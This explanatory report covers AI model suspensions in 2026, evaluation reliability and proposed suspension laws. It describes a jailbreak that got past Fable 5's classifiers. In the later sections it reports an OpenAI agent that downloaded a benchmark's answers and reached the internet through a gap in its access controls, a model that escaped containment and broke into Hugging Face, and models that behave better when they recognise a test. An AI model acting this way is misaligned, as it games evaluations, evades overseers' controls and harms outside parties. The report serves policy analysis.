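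For AI models, the law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to plan for a model becoming unavailable and, where feasible, to build their systems around more than one, though it admits this may be expensive and inefficient. A company that would lose $1 million in a suspension like June's, and puts the chance of another at 10% a year, should be willing to pay up to $100,000 a year for a fallback that prevents the whole loss. It should also test the fallback on its real work. The users Lai studied had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks, and instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

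Staged withdrawal gives people time to adapt, but it is a bad choice when the danger is immediate, because the harm continues in the meantime. Notice also doesn't satisfy everyone. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o in February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep the model, found users still debating the notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready.

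Exemptions, like those for some phenformin patients, can protect the people a suspension would hurt most. The June order instead divided users by nationality, which had little to do with how badly they needed the models or how safely they would use them. Anthropic presumably knew which organisations had access to Mythos 5, so the government could have let vetted security teams continue while it investigated. Under the order as written, Anthropic might have kept serving some Americans if it could have checked users' nationality, but it could hardly have set up such checks in 90 minutes.

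## On what evidence were two AI models suspended in June 2026?

The US Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The main known evidence against them was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) and used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. Officials later mentioned tests of their own but gave no detailed results.

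### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations, which used it to defend their systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked what looked like requests for help with a cyberattack or answers that provided it. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

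Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the company about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Jassy said he was worried about other companies' models too.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at Anthropic who said that officials phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An administration official said they had been trying to persuade Anthropic for hours before the call. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received the written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

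The government acted about a day after Amazon's warning. On 26 June the department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### What the jailbreak revealed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

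Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It said the jailbreak had only got past the blocks on requests in this safety margin and hadn't unlocked any ability unique to Mythos. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

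The tests on weaker models are good evidence that nothing in Amazon's report was especially dangerous. They are less informative about the jailbreak itself, because a bypass tried on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. An official who had just learned of the bypass could reasonably have wanted to know what else it made possible.

Anthropic was also judging its own product. It showed the report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask and that the model was meant to answer.

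### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave a legal reason but almost no facts. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He didn't explain what those users could do with them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said the administration acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said it had received no details of the threat when the ultimatum came. In both accounts, Anthropic argued the finding was minor and left the models running.

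Sacks's description is hard to reconcile with eight other models writing the same code, unless the government knew something Anthropic didn't. Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Fortune (2026) noted that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. If CAISI tested the jailbreak before the order, it had about a day to do so.

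Distrust had been growing before anyone found the jailbreak. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. This may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak.

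### Why an export control?

The government had no power designed for suspending an AI model. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. But the government could act quickly under export law by using an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. BIS can send one without first proposing a rule or inviting comments, and Kessler said it didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either.

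The letter relied on two powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The other comes from a BIS regulation that applies when there is "an unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use in or by certain countries, including China and Russia.

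That finding concerns who might obtain a product, unlike the "unsafe condition" the FAA needs for an airworthiness directive. The department therefore didn't have to find a defect in Fable 5 or show that anyone had misused it. The regulation doesn't define how large a risk is unacceptable. It also requires BIS to presume that it will refuse any licence application, so applying for licences was unlikely to help Anthropic.

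The regulation names particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. It applied to those inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, so the company cut off access for everyone.

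The government apparently wanted the models taken offline. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official as saying that Amodei read the letter, realised it would force the models offline and rang Lutnick, who told him that this was the goal.

It is doubtful that the law allowed the order. Fable 5 users send prompts over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still thinks the legal theory is plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.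 On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down.

### How the models came back

The letter didn't say what Anthropic had to fix. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Press reports said the officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods.

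Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and made changes, but CAISI and the NSA judged the first ones inadequate, the US official told Axios. Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could limit it to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its return depended on the classifiers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

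A 99% success rate protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker, and it also analyses usage for signs of misuse. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it can't be used to predict how the classifier would handle a new one.

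According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, the government's own testers had weakened much of the case for the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it is hard to reconcile with the report that CAISI had told the company to do more.

In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to supply computing power for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's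 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

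| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

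The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores.

The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

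By this standard Amazon's jailbreak was also level 0, if Anthropic's tests were right. That should make a regulator a little wary of the scale, because the company whose models the government suspended helped write it. Reviewers may also score a jailbreak too low if researchers have tried it only on easy problems, since they can score only what it has been seen to do. The power to raise the score reduces this risk if someone uses it.

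The draft also doesn't say at what level anyone should suspend a model. For the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the government to have its own process for collecting jailbreak reports, assessing them and choosing a response to match.

### Critics and defenders

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that officials had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Some supporters of AI regulation also objected. A Transformer commentary, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argued that the order had not improved safety and that the administration had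 chosen its least accountable tool. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The order's defenders mostly blame Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, agrees that Anthropic should have said yes when officials asked it to look again at its safeguards. He also thinks the government should have had a formal process instead of relying on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

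Some people suspected that the export order was revenge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports a judge's later criticism of the Pentagon, but that case did not concern the export order, which came from a different department. The administration also restricted a comparable OpenAI model two weeks after the June order, which suggests it was worried about more than one company.

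A halt of a few days seems defensible because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, most users could switch to another model, and nobody outside Anthropic could be sure how far the jailbreak went. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days is harder to defend. Government testers could have quickly checked whether other models produced the same results. If they did check, officials never explained why the answer didn't matter.

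### Compared with a grounding

Similarly, the FAA issued its January 2024 order on the 737 MAX 9 within about a day of a single incident.

| | 737 MAX 9 grounding | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Published evidence | A missing door plug, described in a public directive | None; the letter was private until reporters obtained it |
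| Scope | Only MAX 9s with door plugs | Both models, for all foreign nationals |
| Return condition | Approved inspection and any repairs | None stated, except a licence |

The FAA's conditions for returning an aircraft to service can also be vague, as they were for the 787, but the airlines knew which part they had to fix. Anthropic had to negotiate with the government to work out what would satisfy it.

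The two suspensions also differed in scope. The FAA did not ground the 737-900ER, which has the same door plug, because it had a long safe record. Commerce did not suspend GPT-5.5, although by Anthropic's account it could find the same flaws as Fable 5. An official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't exceed the bar set by Mythos. That reasoning makes sense if the government feared what a better jailbreak might unlock, but then Amazon's results were only a small part of its case.

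### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model to reach that threshold. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Nobody had reported a jailbreak, and a source said the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

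OpenAI agreed and announced a limited preview on 26 June. It planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three versions of the model, Sol, Terra and Luna, would launch publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

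This was a graduated restriction on a model not yet released to the public, so no users lost anything they already relied on. It was also officially voluntary. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

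## Can test results justify suspending an AI model before it does harm?

Test results can justify suspending an AI model before it does harm, at least briefly, if the possible harm is very large and users have a substitute. The FDA can stop a drug trial on laboratory data alone, and US officials cited no actual injury when they cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026. But current tests are better at giving reasons to suspect that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

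### The case for acting early, and against it

Some harms would be too large, or too hard to reverse, to wait for. The FAA learned how dangerous the 737 MAX was from two crashes that killed 346 people. If an AI model helped someone release an engineered disease, the first incident might kill far more people, and suspending the model afterwards wouldn't stop the disease. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for assessing risks before a model's release, and considered giving authorities the power to enforce safety standards.

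In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should consider predictions, simulations and deliberate attacks on a model as well as harm that has already happened. They warn of "potentially irreversible harms" but note that experts disagree about how likely these are.

The rule p × h > c partly supports this argument. If a dangerous model would do 1,000 times as much harm each week as its suspension would cost, a regulator should suspend any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. That might include nearly every capable model, and the regulator would have to guess h. So the rule is useful here only if tests can separate the dangerous models from the rest.

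Critics doubt that test results can justify suspending a model before it does harm. A model that writes a working cyberattack in a laboratory hasn't attacked anyone, and a real attack usually requires someone who wants to carry it out and can get past the model's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are no agreed methods for measuring even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, let alone the risk that people lose control of it. OpenAI has proposed that the government's testing body, CAISI, develop such methods with the companies it would test.

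A power to suspend a model before it causes injury is also easy to misuse. Anyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, but officials can choose which test to run on a model and keep the result secret. In June 2026 the government published no test results, so outsiders could not easily rule out revenge as a motive. Letting an independent laboratory repeat the test would answer much of this objection without publishing instructions for an attack.

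### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do without safeguards, while tests of safeguards measure how hard those safeguards are to bypass, for example with a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology who tried models both with and without safeguards. A regulator needs both results because a very capable model may be fairly safe to release if its safeguards are good.

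Behavioural tests check whether a model does harm that no user asked for, such as deceiving people, pursuing hidden aims or doing badly in a test to conceal its abilities. Some of OpenAI's outside testers could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives.

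### What would make a company stop?

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One common element METR lists is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company has suitable protections.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a firm version of this commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of capability with required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

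Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy on 24 February 2026, and no test result alone now obliges the company to stop (Anthropic, 2026). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies instead on risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation for the change. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

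In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and prevents only its own share of the harm. But that reasoning supports a rule that binds every company, and it suggests that regulators can't count on a voluntary halt when competition is strongest.

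OpenAI's policy has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leaders, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In December 2025, the company said it would plan as though new models could reach the High level (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*), so it didn't need to prove the danger before preparing for it.

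On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, the highest in its framework, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI held back some training, isolated its research systems more strictly and prepared stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Reaching the threshold therefore led to a partial delay. OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough, and by then it was already rewriting the framework.

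Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was looser about halts. It set capability levels and ran tests meant to give warning before a model reached one.

| Company | Finding | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Model nearing a level for which protections aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No single finding | Risk report and a case-by-case judgement | Anthropic, with some external review |
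| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Halt further development | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its safety group |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Model reaches a warning threshold and existing protections aren't enough | Possible hold on deployment or development | Google's internal governance bodies |

### How far can regulators trust the results?

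A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% at telling them apart and people scored 92%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect result is 100%. Later that year, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models acted deceptively less often when they identified a situation as a test.

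In September 2026, an OpenAI agent doing a search task in training guessed that the question might come from BrowseComp, a published test of web research. It then downloaded the test's questions and scoring script from an offline copy of the web and searched them for the answer, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A high score achieved this way would show little about the agent's research skill.

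Results also depend on how much effort the testers make. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Testing one agent for an hour would have shown little of what such a group could do, but a result that takes thousands of agents is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could achieve. A regulator therefore needs to know the tools, time and computing power used to produce a result before comparing it with a threshold.

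Tests can miss failures that appear only in long or unusual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that the company had trained to work for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited use by staff, it failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

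False-alarm rates are harder to establish, because researchers have no large set of models that they know to be dangerous or safe. These rates matter because, when few models are dangerous, even a fairly accurate test can flag more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, would be dangerous.

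Whether 32% is enough depends on the threshold c/h. If the threshold is 10%, the regulator should suspend every flagged model, even though about two in three are safe. If it is 60%, because users have no good substitute, the regulator needs more evidence. A second test with the same accuracy would help a lot, provided its errors were independent of the first test's.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Dangerous after failing one test | Dangerous after failing two independent tests | Dangerous after passing one test |
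|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% | 2.7% |

In practice, the two tests' errors may not be independent. If a harmless behavior, such as discussing attacks in detail, makes a model fail both tests, the second failure adds little evidence that the model is dangerous.

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise that they are being tested and behave well. The test then catches 45% of dangerous models instead of 90%. A flagged model still has a 19% chance of being dangerous, nearly four times the starting figure of 5%. But a model that passes has a 3.1% chance, not much below the starting figure. Recognition therefore weakens a pass as evidence of safety more than it weakens a flag as evidence of danger, and a company shouldn't expect a pass to settle a regulator's doubts.

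Switching a hosted model off and on again, as Anthropic did in June, also costs a company little compared with parking and restarting an aircraft fleet. A regulator can therefore often suspend a model first and run the second test during the suspension.

### When OpenAI stopped its own models

OpenAI has halted its own work several times, but it withdrew something from the general public in only one of these cases. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

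The evidence for that reversal came from users' complaints rather than from tests. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The decision to reverse it was easy because the older version was ready and hardly anyone depended on the new one.

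The 2026 pauses mainly concerned training and internal research. In July, during a cybersecurity test meant to reveal danger before it caused harm, an unreleased OpenAI model got around its containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume separately.

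On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The evidence about Astra was pre-harm evidence, but it's impossible to tell whether it would have led to a pause without the incident.

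Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September. The agent that had looked up BrowseComp also found a gap in the system that controlled which web addresses it could reach, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. In its safety argument, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

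Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI made the wider decision to pause training on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents involving government websites. The company promised to resume only when "confident" that it had additional safeguards. It ended the pause on 1 October, after adding two independent layers of protection, but decided never to resume training the model involved.

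| Halt | What stopped | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A released update to GPT-4o | Users' complaints about flattery | Permanent |
| July 2026 | Staff access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use | Until OpenAI had improved its safeguards |
| Disclosed August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Break-in at Hugging Face and early results for Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
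| September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Agent reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the September job (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so they should probably have stopped the job in its first hour.

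OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the halt works even if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, so if most of the 2.5 hours in September went on reaching a decision, a faster switch would have saved little time. Because the system covers research jobs, its speed doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model from customers.

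OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most capable models. Missing evidence could then stop a training run, much as missing information can stop a drug trial. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

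### Published weights and internal use

Suspending a model is much harder once its developer has published its weights. Anyone can then download and copy them, run the model on their own computers, and remove many of its safeguards with further training. A government could order websites to stop offering the weights and companies to stop hosting the model, but it couldn't find and delete every copy. Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 because its users had never received the weights.

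The threshold for delaying the publication of weights should therefore be lower. In the invented example from the first section, a dangerous product does $500 million of harm a week and a suspension costs $50 million a week. Suppose decisive tests will take four weeks, and a dangerous model would go on doing harm for a year once its weights were public. Waiting costs $200 million if the model is safe, while publishing a dangerous one causes $26 billion of harm, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of danger is more than about 1%. The threshold stays at 10% for a model that the company could switch off after the tests.

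Publishing weights also lets independent researchers examine the model closely and protects users from losing it through a mistaken or political suspension. Any decision to wait should take these benefits into account. They may justify publishing many models, but publication still can't be undone if it proves to be a mistake.

A model can be dangerous even when the public has no access to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model used inside a company might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent this. At OpenAI, models that staff use for ordinary work can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats the move from isolated research to such use as a major change in risk.

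OpenAI didn't plan to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so an order barring the company from offering it to customers would not have prevented the break-in. A useful order would have had to restrict how OpenAI itself trained, tested and used the model.

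## What evidence would AI suspension laws require?

In December 2026, European Union law allowed officials to take an AI model off the market because of the risk it posed. The United States had only proposals, two of which would allow a suspension only if a model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

### The law in force in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", but a company that refuses risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

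A case might begin when a panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission under Article 90 that it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91 and have the model tested under Article 92. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. Article 93 doesn't set that standard for withdrawing a model, although under EU law officials should generally have stronger reasons for harsher measures.

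The Commission does not have to wait for someone to be hurt, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health and safety. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond, but the Commission can act sooner in urgent cases. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, too late to be used in the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

Article 79 covers AI systems built for a particular use, such as screening job applicants, and puts national authorities in charge of them. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban the system provisionally. Article 79 also took effect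 in August, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so fewer rules apply to those systems until then.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, a Democratic congressman was still pushing for a committee to consider it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have a new Democratic majority (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

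Section 8 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 text) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and set out the facts and reasons in writing.

Before making that finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" of the same risk. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate to allow it. The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill doesn't define.

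A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only if the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what would end it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a company's request to lift it.

Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore have a model suspended for 45 days without a judge considering the evidence, and if the Secretary let the order lapse, no judge would ever consider it. This may well be constitutional, since the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official. But 45 days is a long time when companies release new models every few months.

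### The other American proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown or a milder measure only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

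Such an incident could be unintended conduct by a model that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in economic damage. It could also be a model hiding an action from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, even if nobody was hurt. The bill therefore requires an incident to have already happened, but it can be a fairly small one.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so it is unclear whether it would cover the break-in that preceded the bill. OpenAI's two models were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and the company could argue that the break-in was part of the test. The government could answer that a test has to stay in a controlled environment.

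The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, which matters because OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop a runaway job in September 2026. California's recommendations would similarly have companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself.

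The recommendations, published on 18 November, aren't yet a bill. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation from January.

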